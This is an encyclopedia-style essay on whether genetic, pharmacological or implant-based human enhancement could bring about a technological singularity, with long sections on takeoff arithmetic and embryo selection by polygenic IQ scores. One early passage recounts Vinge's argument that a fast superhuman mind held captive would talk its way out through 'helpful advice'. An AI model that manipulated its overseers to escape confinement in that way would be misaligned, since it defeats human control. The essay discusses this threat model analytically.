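# Cognitive and Perceptual Enhancement as a Path to the Technological Singularity, and the Risks to Autonomy and Safety

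## The singularity, human enhancement and how they are linked

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast that people can no longer predict or steer it. That intelligence could belong to a machine, as most discussion assumes, or to people who had raised their own powers of thought far enough through genetic changes, drugs, brain implants or close work with computers. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) did most to spread the term, thought that enhancing people was probably the easier way to reach it.

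The word "singularity" was used in this sense before Vinge. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He expected a sharp break by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can run "what if" trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a mind that ran such trials much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the other animals.

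Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it was happening, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Both companies build AI models.

### The intelligence explosion and superintelligence

The mechanism behind most versions of the singularity comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far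 behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. That passage does not mention pace, but Vinge suggested that each round of more intelligent minds would take less time to arrive than the last. The term "singularity" now usually covers both ideas.

Good also answered an objection that bears on human enhancement. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor buy, but he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could achieve ultraintelligence for double the cost. His reply depends on builders being able to make a machine more capable by spending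 more on it, which nobody in 1965 knew how to do with a brain. Human enhancement is the attempt to find a way to make brains more capable. Whether enhanced people could then sustain Good's loop is a harder question.

The explosion would produce a superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined this as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including wisdom, social skill and scientific creativity. His definition allows it to be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. His later and better-known definition, reproduced in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, similarly describes a mind that outperforms humans by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest". A note on the same page adds that a human with enough technological augmentation could meet the definition.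 A company or the scientific community could not. These can do things that no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are not intellects, and they do worse than a single brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
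2. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. Interfaces between people and computers may become so intimate that one could reasonably call the users superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Progress in computer hardware drives the first three paths, and only the first does not involve people. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, and contrasted it with AI. In its wider sense, the term covers any way of making people more capable thinkers, including biological methods, as opposed to building a separate artificial mind.

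He argued that amplifying a mind is easier than building one, because a builder must first work out what a mind is, while amplification starts from a working example in which "the hardest development problems have already been solved". The projects he proposed were modest. They included human–computer teams in chess tournaments, software that would make a group of people more effective than its members, and network access for people away from their desks. He thought that the Internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity first. Much of what he proposed is now common. Billions of people carry a networked computer, yet no network has become a superhuman intelligence, which is some evidence against the second route in its simple form. By Bostrom's test, a network of people would have to become something like a single intellect, and more connections do not obviously produce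 one.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a human-equivalent mind running faster, and he used it to argue that nobody could safely confine even this lesser kind. A person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly would live through a year in about half a minute of the captors' time. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, which Vinge explained with the example of a dog. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time seems unlikely to produce a single human insight, though the outcome might be different if the mind were rewired first.

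Chips can run faster, but living neurons fire about a hundred times a second, and no known drug or gene comes close to speeding them up a millionfold. Reaching superhuman intelligence from a human starting point would therefore depend mostly on organizing the brain better, adding more of it, or connecting it to something outside it. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. It is unclear whether a person who went that far would still be one person.

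### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of amplifying intelligence is about as old as the field of AI. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) noted that people had for over a century commanded physical power far beyond that of their own bodies, and he saw no reason why machines should not do the same for intellectual power. He reasoned that solving a problem is largely a matter of selecting the right item from a set of possibilities, as in a puzzle or an intelligence test. Since machines can amplify the power to select, they can amplify intelligence. Time's *Science* column compared the result to a bulldozer's engine and quoted Ashby's remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers". Generating possibilities is therefore easy, and the amplifier's task is to select among them.

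*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed tightly coupling computers to their users, with people setting the goals, framing the hypotheses and judging the results while computers did the preparatory work. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the founders of interactive computing, had recorded his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, through tasks such as finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He expected machines alone to eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and guessed that the partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years until then. Good also expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines in very close partnership until an ultraintelligent machine existed.

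In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart asked where the extra intelligence in such a partnership resides. He credited Ashby with the phrase "intelligence amplification" and at first rejected it, because he had no plan to make people natively smarter. He accepted it once he considered the intelligence of the whole system, which includes a trained person, language, methods and physical tools. That system can show more intelligence than an unaided human could, even though the person's brain is unchanged. To show how much the tools matter, Engelbart's group tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and tiring. He suggested that a civilization with brains as good as ours but only brick pencils would have kept different records and worked out fewer long arguments.

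### What counts as enhancement

*Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg) defines cognitive enhancement as the amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) uses the same definition and counts perception among these capacities, along with attention, understanding, memory and reasoning. The definition is broad enough to include e-mail, academic peer review and the convention against personal attacks in argument.

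A narrower usage is more helpful for asking what could make a person more intelligent. In this sense, cognitive enhancement means improving someone's memory, attention, learning or reasoning beyond treating illness. Perceptual enhancement means sharpening a sense, extending its range or adding a new one. One can occur without the other. For example, a person who could see ultraviolet light would have more to think about but might not think any better.

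Both definitions require a distinction between enhancement and therapy, and Engelbart's question requires one between changing a person and giving them a tool. Everyday cases make both distinctions harder to draw.

Whether something is therapy depends on who is using it and what counts as normal for them. Coffee is an enhancement when a rested, healthy person drinks it. For someone who slept three hours, the same cup brings alertness back toward normal, which looks more like a remedy, although there is no illness to treat. Coffee works inside the brain and so changes the person, but only for a few hours. Eyeglasses are therapy because they bring poor sight up to the usual standard, and they are a tool that the wearer can take off. In a telescope, the same optics extend anyone's sight beyond the human range.

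A cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical signals on a deaf person's hearing nerve, is therapy on any account, but it blurs the line between person and tool. A surgeon places part of the device inside the head and the patient has to learn to hear through it, so it is both equipment and a change in the person. A search engine, by contrast, leaves the brain largely unchanged but greatly increases what the user can find out. Bostrom and Roache rank the World Wide Web among the most powerful cognitive enhancements yet developed. The gain belongs to Engelbart's system of person plus tool and lasts only as long as the connection does.

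Schooling is hard to reconcile with the view that enhancement is suspect in itself. It aims to improve concentration, memory and critical thinking as well as teach facts, and it treats no illness. Its effects can last a lifetime, and governments make it compulsory.

Bostrom and Roache expect the line between therapy and enhancement to blur further as treatments improve, for example when doctors try to preserve full mental performance into old age. They also point out that the line has legal force. Regulators license medicines for diseases, so a drug that helps healthy people concentrate reaches them most easily if someone first classes them as ill. They suspect that drugs, implants and genetic engineering attract more moral concern than schools and computers mainly because of their novelty, and that acceptance will grow with experience, as it did with oral contraceptives and IVF. Novelty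 is probably part of the reason, but people can stop drinking coffee or using a search engine on their own, while someone with an electrode in the brain may need a surgeon to stop using it, and that difference will remain after implants become familiar.

The distinction between person and tool matters more for the singularity than the distinction between therapy and enhancement. Licklider had already noticed automated systems in which the remaining human operators were there "more to help than to be helped". As a tool takes over more of the thinking, an amplified person becomes more like a machine with a human attached, and Vinge's third route (human-computer interfaces) becomes harder to distinguish from his first (artificial intelligence).

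### IQ and what it leaves out

Claims about enhancement are usually stated in IQ points. Test makers scale scores so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145.

An IQ score is essentially a rank. Someone with a score of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with 100, because the scale has no true zero and its points are not units of thinking power. A gain of about 30 to 50 points or more (two to more than three standard deviations), which might be called strong amplification, would raise an average person to between 130 and 150. About one person in 2,300 scores 150 or higher, so the world already contains millions of such people. The same 50-point gain would raise someone from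 145 to 195, a level the bell curve predicts for about one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population. Test makers would therefore have nobody to calibrate the score against. IQ can describe the first steps of amplification, but it stops being meaningful before superintelligence is reached.

Even within its proper range, the score is a proxy for the ability to solve problems. Bostrom and Roache call it an imperfect measure of general cognitive capacity, while noting that higher capacity is associated with better health, fewer accidents, lower mortality and better results in education. These correlations between people do not guarantee that raising one person's score would bring the same benefits, and a score can rise without much else improving. Memory tricks can improve performance on specific memorization tasks by more than 1,000 percent, but someone who had practiced them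 might do very well on a memory test and be no better at chemistry. Vinge judged in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, which, if he was right, means that top marks fall far short of superintelligence.

### What enhancement puts at risk

The dangers depend on the route. A treatment that changes how someone thinks may also change what that person cares about, a side effect called value drift. A device that can read or alter brain activity raises the question of who controls it, and advocates of cognitive liberty claim that each person has a right to decide whether and how anyone reads or alters their mind. Surgery can injure, implants can fail, and outsiders may gain access to them. Competition at work or school could make enhancement hard to refuse, parents would choose for children who cannot consent, and unequal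 access might create what Vinge called "a rather sinister elite". Enhancement could also affect how humanity fares when superintelligence arrives. Smarter people might handle it better, or they might only bring it sooner. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer path, but he worried that enhanced humans would keep their evolved aggression.

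## Could enhanced minds set off an intelligence explosion?

Good wrote about machines, but his argument has a version for people. A reader's comment in *SRG 4* (2014), an online reading-group page on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, replaces the ultraintelligent machine with an ultraintelligent person, who could produce better people just as Good's machine could design better machines. The commenter then asks whether this works. It does if four premises hold:

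1. People can raise human intelligence well past its present peak.
2. Raising it is work that greater intelligence speeds up.
3. Each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.
4. Nothing stops the process early.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be AI of human-level intelligence, then AI more intelligent than any human, then superintelligence, which he pictures as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step works by induction. If every system in a series can create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, a long enough series reaches superintelligence. Each step carries the proviso "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, unwillingness and deliberate prevention. The same argument applied to enhanced humans can skip the first step, because people already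 have human-level intelligence, but it still needs the other two.

Chalmers distinguishes this intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which the designers think faster. Either could happen alone, but intelligence would rise much faster if both did. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is 10 percent more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The successor does its two years of thinking in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to 4, infinitely many generations would fit into four years if there were no physical limits. Neurons do not double in speed, so enhanced people could shorten their cycles only by needing less thought for the same work. If they failed to do so, they might still reach superintelligence, but slowly.

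### Algernon's law

The idea that people can raise intelligence above its present peak faces an objection from evolution. If greater intelligence helped our ancestors, natural selection should already have spread any simple way of getting it. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996) states this as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The name comes from the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. Yudkowsky reasoned that the human brain had expanded enormously in recent evolutionary time and that the major natural mutations seemed to have occurred already. If a simple mutation gave a huge boost and still did not spread, it must have had a drawback.

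In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor involved in learning, and the mice learned better. They were also more sensitive to pain, as David Pearce, a philosopher who favors radical enhancement, recounts in *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012). Pearce suggests that a person with the same change could offset the added sensitivity with a second edit, to a gene that regulates pain. He concedes that the factors to consider multiply quickly.

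The law is weak because it assumes that evolution has had time to try every simple improvement. Finney (2002), in a mailing-list reply to Yudkowsky, pointed out that the human line has had perhaps 50,000 generations since its intelligence began to diverge from that of the apes. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many generations in about six years. JanBrauner (2019), in *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, offered iodine supplements and coffee as counterexamples. Both improve thinking, but iodine only brings deficient people up to normal and coffee wears off, so neither shows that a lasting improvement above normal is possible.

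Yudkowsky himself meant the law as a tool for designers. He compared it to Murphy's law, which engineers can overcome, though not by accident. One of his ways around it was to accept the trade-off. He proposed using electrodes to stimulate particular emotions in children, hoping the brain would then devote more neurons to the mental skills those emotions call on. Other abilities would shrink. Such a "Specialist" might solve problems nobody else could, and so widen what humanity can do without being more intelligent overall. The scheme was highly speculative, and he admitted that there was basically no way to predict the side effects.

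### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg give a more systematic treatment in *The Wisdom of Nature*, later updated with van der Merwe as *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021). For any proposed enhancement, they ask why, if it is so beneficial, people have not already evolved that way. They accept three kinds of answer: conditions have changed, evolution could not have produced the trait, or people want something that evolution did not favor. If none of these answers applies, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback.

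The brain makes up about 2 percent of body mass but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, and about 60 percent in newborns. A brain that needed even more energy was a serious burden for hunter-gatherers who often ran short of food, and a baby's head also had to fit through the birth canal. Today food is plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can deliver babies by cesarean section, so a brain that is somewhat larger or uses more energy might now have few drawbacks.

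It is unclear how much a larger brain would help. Brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.4 in humans, so size statistically accounts for only about 16 percent of the variation in ability between people. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as noting that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours and are not superintelligent.

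Stimulants that reduce the need for sleep meet the challenge less well. Sleep saves energy, which people can now replace by eating more, but it also has functions that scientists understand poorly. Bostrom and colleagues therefore advise caution, because it is unclear what users give up by sleeping less.

Evolution could probably never have produced some improvements, such as fast silicon chips to assist neurons. Others would require it to pass through intermediate stages that are worse than the starting point. The appendix may be an example. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so natural selection cannot remove it gradually. A surgeon can remove it in one operation, and a genetic engineer could in principle make many interdependent changes at once. Good mutations can also be too recent to have spread. A recessive mutation that raises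 fitness by 0.1 percent needs about 9,200 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation.

Pointing to new materials does not answer the challenge if evolution could have achieved the same effect by other means. An implant maker who promises better memory has to explain why brains did not evolve better memory using neurons, not just say that evolution had no silicon.

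People also want abilities that natural selection did not favor. A talent for formal mathematics brought our ancestors few extra children, but someone who works at a desk might trade some sense of smell or peripheral awareness of movement for it. TsviBT (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, adds that people could select for intelligence more strongly than nature did. This may be the best answer because it needs no new design for the brain. Helpful genetic variants already exist, spread across billions of people, and nobody has all of them.

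These answers make it plausible that people could exceed the present peak, although the size of the possible genetic gains is in dispute. An explosion would require them to do so repeatedly. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if its users can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction does not obviously qualify, he notes, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Genetic engineering might make it extendible, but researchers would eventually run out of existing variants to select and would then have to invent improvements to the brain, which they do not understand well.

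### Do more intelligent people make better enhancers?

Chalmers calls the crucial assumption in the machine argument the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defends it by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The two are close together on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing helped bring about the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

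The example favors the thesis because its decisive step was an idea, but much of the work of enhancing people is collecting data, running trials and waiting to see how the subjects turn out. A brilliant geneticist may choose better experiments but cannot make a child's brain mature sooner. Replies to the comment about the ultraintelligent person raised related doubts. One reader imagined someone three standard deviations above John von Neumann and noted that even this person would lack the time and memory to master every field at once. Another imagined a wasp that outclassed all other wasps and still could not build a simple computing machine. Someone far ahead of their own kind may still be unable to create something greater, since that may take resources no individual has.

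There is little evidence on this point. *SRG 4* lists as an open research question how much better someone with an IQ of 150 is at genetics research than one with an IQ of 120. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the return on reinvested intelligence as the key issue in Good's thesis. He proposes that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve, so that historical evidence could count against that curve.

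Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on a single quantity called intelligence, which is useful because IQ soon stops being meaningful. The argument requires only an ability that increases the power to create minds with more of that ability, and that brings other important abilities with it. For machines, he suggests programming. The nearest human equivalent would be skill in genetics and neuroscience. A programmer can test a change to a program quickly, whereas a neuroscientist who wants to improve a healthy brain needs a volunteer, a safe procedure and a long follow-up. The human ability could grow in the same way, but each round of improvement would require much more practical work in addition to thinking.

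### Bostrom's formula and the length of a cycle

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom models the pace of improvement with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If both stay constant, intelligence rises linearly. If optimization power rises in proportion to the intelligence of the people doing the work, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same amount of time. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, growth is linear again. Doublings speed up only if the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance grows faster than intelligence.

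Suppose an upgrade cycle takes two years and each cycle is 20 percent shorter than the last. The cycles take 2, 1.6, 1.28 years and so on, and the whole infinite series adds up to 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 years. The twentieth cycle would last about ten and a half days. This schedule is demanding because people would have to work 25 percent faster in each round, even if the previous round had made them only 10 percent more capable and they had already used up the easy improvements.

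If each cycle requires a child to grow up, which takes 20 years, five cycles would take a century, however clever the children are. Suppose each cycle also includes research, which takes two years in the first cycle and 20 percent less time in each cycle after that. The total would then be about 107 years. It would be 110 if the research always took two years, so faster research would save only about three years.

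The table also includes a middle case, an adult treatment whose first cycle takes two years, including six months of surgery, recovery or safety checks that cannot be shortened. The table runs to 49 cycles because Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as one possible mark of superintelligence, and 49 compounded gains of 10 percent are enough to reach it.

| Upgrade cycle | 5 cycles | 10 cycles | 49 cycles |
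|---|---|---|---|
| Two years, all of it shrinking by 20 percent a cycle | 6.7 years | 8.9 years | 10 years |
| Two years, of which six months never shrink | 7.5 years | 11.7 years | 32 years |
| Twenty years of growing up, plus two years that shrink | 107 years | 209 years | 990 years |

If six months of each cycle are fixed, the pace can never exceed two cycles a year, which is enough to prevent a runaway. A hundredfold gain in 32 years would still transform the world, so the middle case is worth taking seriously if such a treatment exists. On the 20-year cycle, the same gain takes about a millennium. Pearce gives a similar timescale without calculating it. He expects genetic change from parent to child to raise intelligence over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years, which he calls a momentous discontinuity but "not a Biosingularity".

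*Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), another page from the reading group, lists Bostrom's three categories for how quickly human-level machine intelligence might become superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Any loop in which enhanced children must grow up before they can improve the next generation would take decades, so it is slow on this scale.

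Iterated embryo selection is a proposed technique that would fit many rounds of genetic selection into a single generation. It could make the first enhanced children far more intelligent than one round would. But it would not speed up the feedback, because today's scientists would have to direct all the rounds, and the children could help improve the technology only once they were old enough to do research.

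Pearce's own answer relies on adults rather than children. He expects them to edit the genes in their own brain cells, using software to model the effects, and then to use their improved minds to plan the next edit. This is the best hope for a fast biological loop, but it faces two problems. According to TsviBT, gene editing does much less for an adult than for an embryo, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active and the periods of easiest learning have passed. The other problem is testing. Pearce admits that proper long-term trials would take decades and that most formal proposals would probably not get past an ethics committee. He expects enthusiasts to go ahead without approval, and some of them to be harmed. Skipping safety trials can speed up the loop, but a mistake in one round could damage the minds that have to plan the next.

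### What could stop the process early

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle within the process itself. A 10 percent gain in intelligence might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains would compound to only about 21 percent. He doubts that this will happen, since a 10 percent gain could bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the upper limit of possible intelligence. Bengio, by contrast, suggested as an informed guess that people and machines might both reach a limit because the complexity of the problems grows exponentially.

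The economist Robin Hanson, also quoted by Brundage, raises a different objection. He argues that intelligence means being good at many mental tasks, which takes many good parts, so there is no one place to improve it and no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson was writing about AI, but his point applies at least as well to a small group of enhanced people. They would depend on everybody else for discoveries, equipment and money, and would at first contribute only a small part of the total effort. The objection is weaker for a whole society that raised its abilities together.

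Chalmers considers motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, since those who could create more intelligent successors may not want to, or others may prevent them. For machines, he considers the reply that a single system strongly motivated to create better ones might be enough if it came first. A human lineage is easier to interrupt because each generation would need researchers who wanted to continue, parents or patients who agreed to take part, and governments that allowed it. Enhanced children might also choose not to continue the work when they grow up.

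### Brains, machines and Bostrom's conclusion

*A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2014) summarizes Bostrom's conclusion that biological enhancement may produce a weak form of superintelligence by itself, while brain implants are unlikely to produce any. "Weak" here means modestly superior, whereas Vinge's "weak superhumanity" referred to speed. Fully developed superintelligence would come from AI or from emulation, a working copy of a brain in software.

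His reason is that people can copy a digital mind, edit it directly, and give it more memory and processing power, whereas a brain has to fit in a skull and nobody can duplicate or rewrite one. In a 2014 statement in The Conversation, Bostrom said that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of a biological cortex, however much it is enhanced. Chalmers agrees that enhancement which keeps a biological core is likely to be "at best a first stage", after which either enhancement will do away with the core or wholly new systems will take over.

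Although machines have a higher ceiling for intelligence than brains, a person could still count as superintelligent without coming near the physical limits of computation. That would not be enough for an intelligence explosion, which depends on how quickly one improvement leads to another, and machines have the advantage there too.

Pearce objects to this contrast. He expects enhanced people to build AI into their bodies and brains and use it to improve their own genes, so that people and AI improve each other. In his view, biological humanity would then drive the intelligence explosion instead of watching it. This could greatly shorten the research part of each cycle. But the software can improve much faster than the tissue. A commenter on the *Visualization* page expected such a hybrid to hand over more and more of its thinking to the software, until the organic brain was a tiny fraction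 of the whole. Chalmers classifies people who think partly with implants or other computing parts as artificial systems. If most of the improvement happens in the software, his label seems right, and the result is a machine intelligence explosion.

Enhanced people could also bring about a singularity without a sustained loop of human enhancement. Bostrom argued that they would make faster progress in computer science and so hasten the day when machines overtake humanity, though he thought it better on balance for more capable people to manage the transition. A single enhanced generation might be enough to speed up that progress. But a child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn 20 in 2047, so enhancement before birth can hasten machine superintelligence only if that is still more than about two decades away. A strong treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up.

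## Genetic selection and editing for intelligence

Genetic methods could raise intelligence without anyone understanding how the brain produces it. People differ at millions of places in their DNA, and researchers can measure which differences are associated with higher test scores, then try to give a child more of them. Parents who use in vitro fertilization (IVF) can already pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, and choosing the top-ranked embryo adds a few points on average. Proposals for gains of 30 to 50 points rely on laboratory steps that nobody has yet made work in humans.

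### How a polygenic score works

Within the normal range, no single gene makes much difference to intelligence. Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and a polygenic score predicts a trait by adding these effects up. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people.
2. For each variant, they estimate how much the average result changes with each copy a person carries, which can be none, one or two. This is a genome-wide association study.
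3. They shrink or drop the unreliable estimates, and correct for the fact that people tend to inherit neighboring variants together.
4. They add up the variants in people outside the original group, weighting each by its estimated effect, and compare the totals with those people's test results.

The comparison in the last step gives the share of variance explained, the usual measure of a score's strength. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at about 0.35. TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a public score that is slightly stronger.

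To rank embryos, a clinic fertilizes several eggs, lets them grow for about five days and takes a few cells from each. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and computes a score for every embryo, and the parents can ask for the highest-scoring one. Nobody alters any DNA, so the child is one the couple could have had anyway.

### What one round of selection can gain

The average benefit follows from a short formula:

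expected gain = expected best of n draws × spread of the score among siblings

The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. A polygenic score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ has an SD of √0.12 × 15, or about 5.2 IQ points, in the population. Embryos from one couple have half the variance in scores because they share the same two parents, so their SD is 5.2/√2, or about 3.7 points. The best of ten embryos should therefore exceed the average one by 1.54 × 3.7, or about 5.7 points.

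The table applies the formula to scores of different strengths. The first three rows use strengths that researchers or companies have reported, and the last two use estimates of how strong a much better score might be.

| Share of IQ variance explained | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 percent | 2.6 points | 3.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 12 percent | 4.3 points | 5.7 points | 9.2 points |
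| 19 percent | 5.4 points | 7.1 points | 11.6 points |
| 33 percent | 7.1 points | 9.4 points | 15.3 points |
| 50 percent | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |

Each additional embryo adds less to the gain from selection. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by only about 60 percent, and a typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos. A more accurate polygenic score helps more, but the gain grows only with the square root of the variance the score explains, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much.

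The two best-known estimates use the same mathematics, and nearly all of the gap between them comes from the strength of the polygenic score, with the rest coming from the number of embryos. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a gain of about 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that reproduces their table, they assumed that siblings differ by an SD of 7.5 points and that the chosen embryo really was the most intelligent. In the formula, this is equivalent to using a score that explains half the variance in the population. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used a real score that explained 4.3 percent. They simulated offspring by randomly pairing the genomes of 919 young Greek men,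 and found a gain of about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five.

A single couple can also count on much less than the average gain. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with grown children, about ten per family, to see what would have happened if the parents had selected for height. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven families, and in five families that child was shorter than the family average. The height score explained about 24 percent of the variance in height, more than their IQ score explained for IQ, so a similar test for IQ would probably have gone worse. They also calculated what parents of average IQ could expect if they chose among ten embryos using a much better IQ score, one that explained 15 percent of the variance. The child's expected IQ was 106, but the 95 percent range ran from 88 to 125, with about a one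 in four chance of an IQ below 100.

Couples would often get less than the formula predicts. About 60 percent of a 40-year-old woman's embryos have the wrong number of chromosomes, and the top-scoring embryo may not lead to a birth. Parents may also select for more than one trait. If they give equal weight to two unrelated traits, the gain in each falls to about 71 percent of what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

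### Siblings and strangers

The formula assumes that a score predicts as well among siblings as among unrelated people, but scores for intelligence usually do not. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* explains why. Which variants each sibling inherits is close to random, whereas differences between families are systematic and affect every child in the household. Suppose a variant is common in a prosperous region with good schools. A study of unrelated people will attribute some of the schools' effect to the variant, but choosing an embryo that carries it does not give the child better schools. Parents' genes can distort the score in the same way if they affect how much the parents read to all their children.

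*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that cognitive and educational traits show the strongest prediction and the largest family-level effects. The scores that predict best in the population therefore most need checking among siblings. If a variant's effect among siblings is 80 percent of its effect in the population, the 5.7-point gain falls to about 4.5 points, and if it is half, the gain falls to under 3 points.

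Sources disagree about how accurate polygenic scores could ever become within families. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a skeptical analysis, estimates that scores from association studies could explain at most about 14 percent of IQ variance, in which case selecting the best of ten embryos would gain 6 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates a gain of 9 points, based on evidence that common variants explain at least 33 percent of the variance. Neither estimate includes most rare variants, which Karavani and colleagues note may account for more than half of the genetic variation in cognitive ability. Whole-genome sequencing can detect these variants, but estimating the effect of one carried by one person in a thousand requires enormous samples.

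### What companies sell

In June 2025 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a service that compares embryos on intelligence, disease risks, height and eye color. The service cost $5,999, according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In September 2026 the company presented a stronger model that uses about 7 million genetic variants. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that the model explained about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability.

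Nucleus's headline figure for ten embryos, 14.3 IQ points, is the expected difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the lowest. Parents who did not select would get an average embryo, so the gain from selection is the difference between the highest-scoring embryo and the average. Nucleus puts that gain at about 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for a score that explains 19 percent of the variance.

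The 19 percent is harder to assess because it is above the skeptics' ceiling of 14 percent. The figures may differ partly because each side treats test error differently. A short test measures ability imprecisely, so a polygenic score explains more of the underlying ability than of the test result, and correcting for this raises the percentage. Also, Nucleus's result applies to people of European ancestry, and polygenic scores are less accurate in other populations. The service is too new for any child chosen through it to have taken an IQ test.

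On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertising for American industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. It found that the evidence did not show that the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* described the company as still offering predictions of intelligence. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet offer polygenic screening, for lack of evidence that it is safe and effective. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that scientists are divided over such companies' promises.

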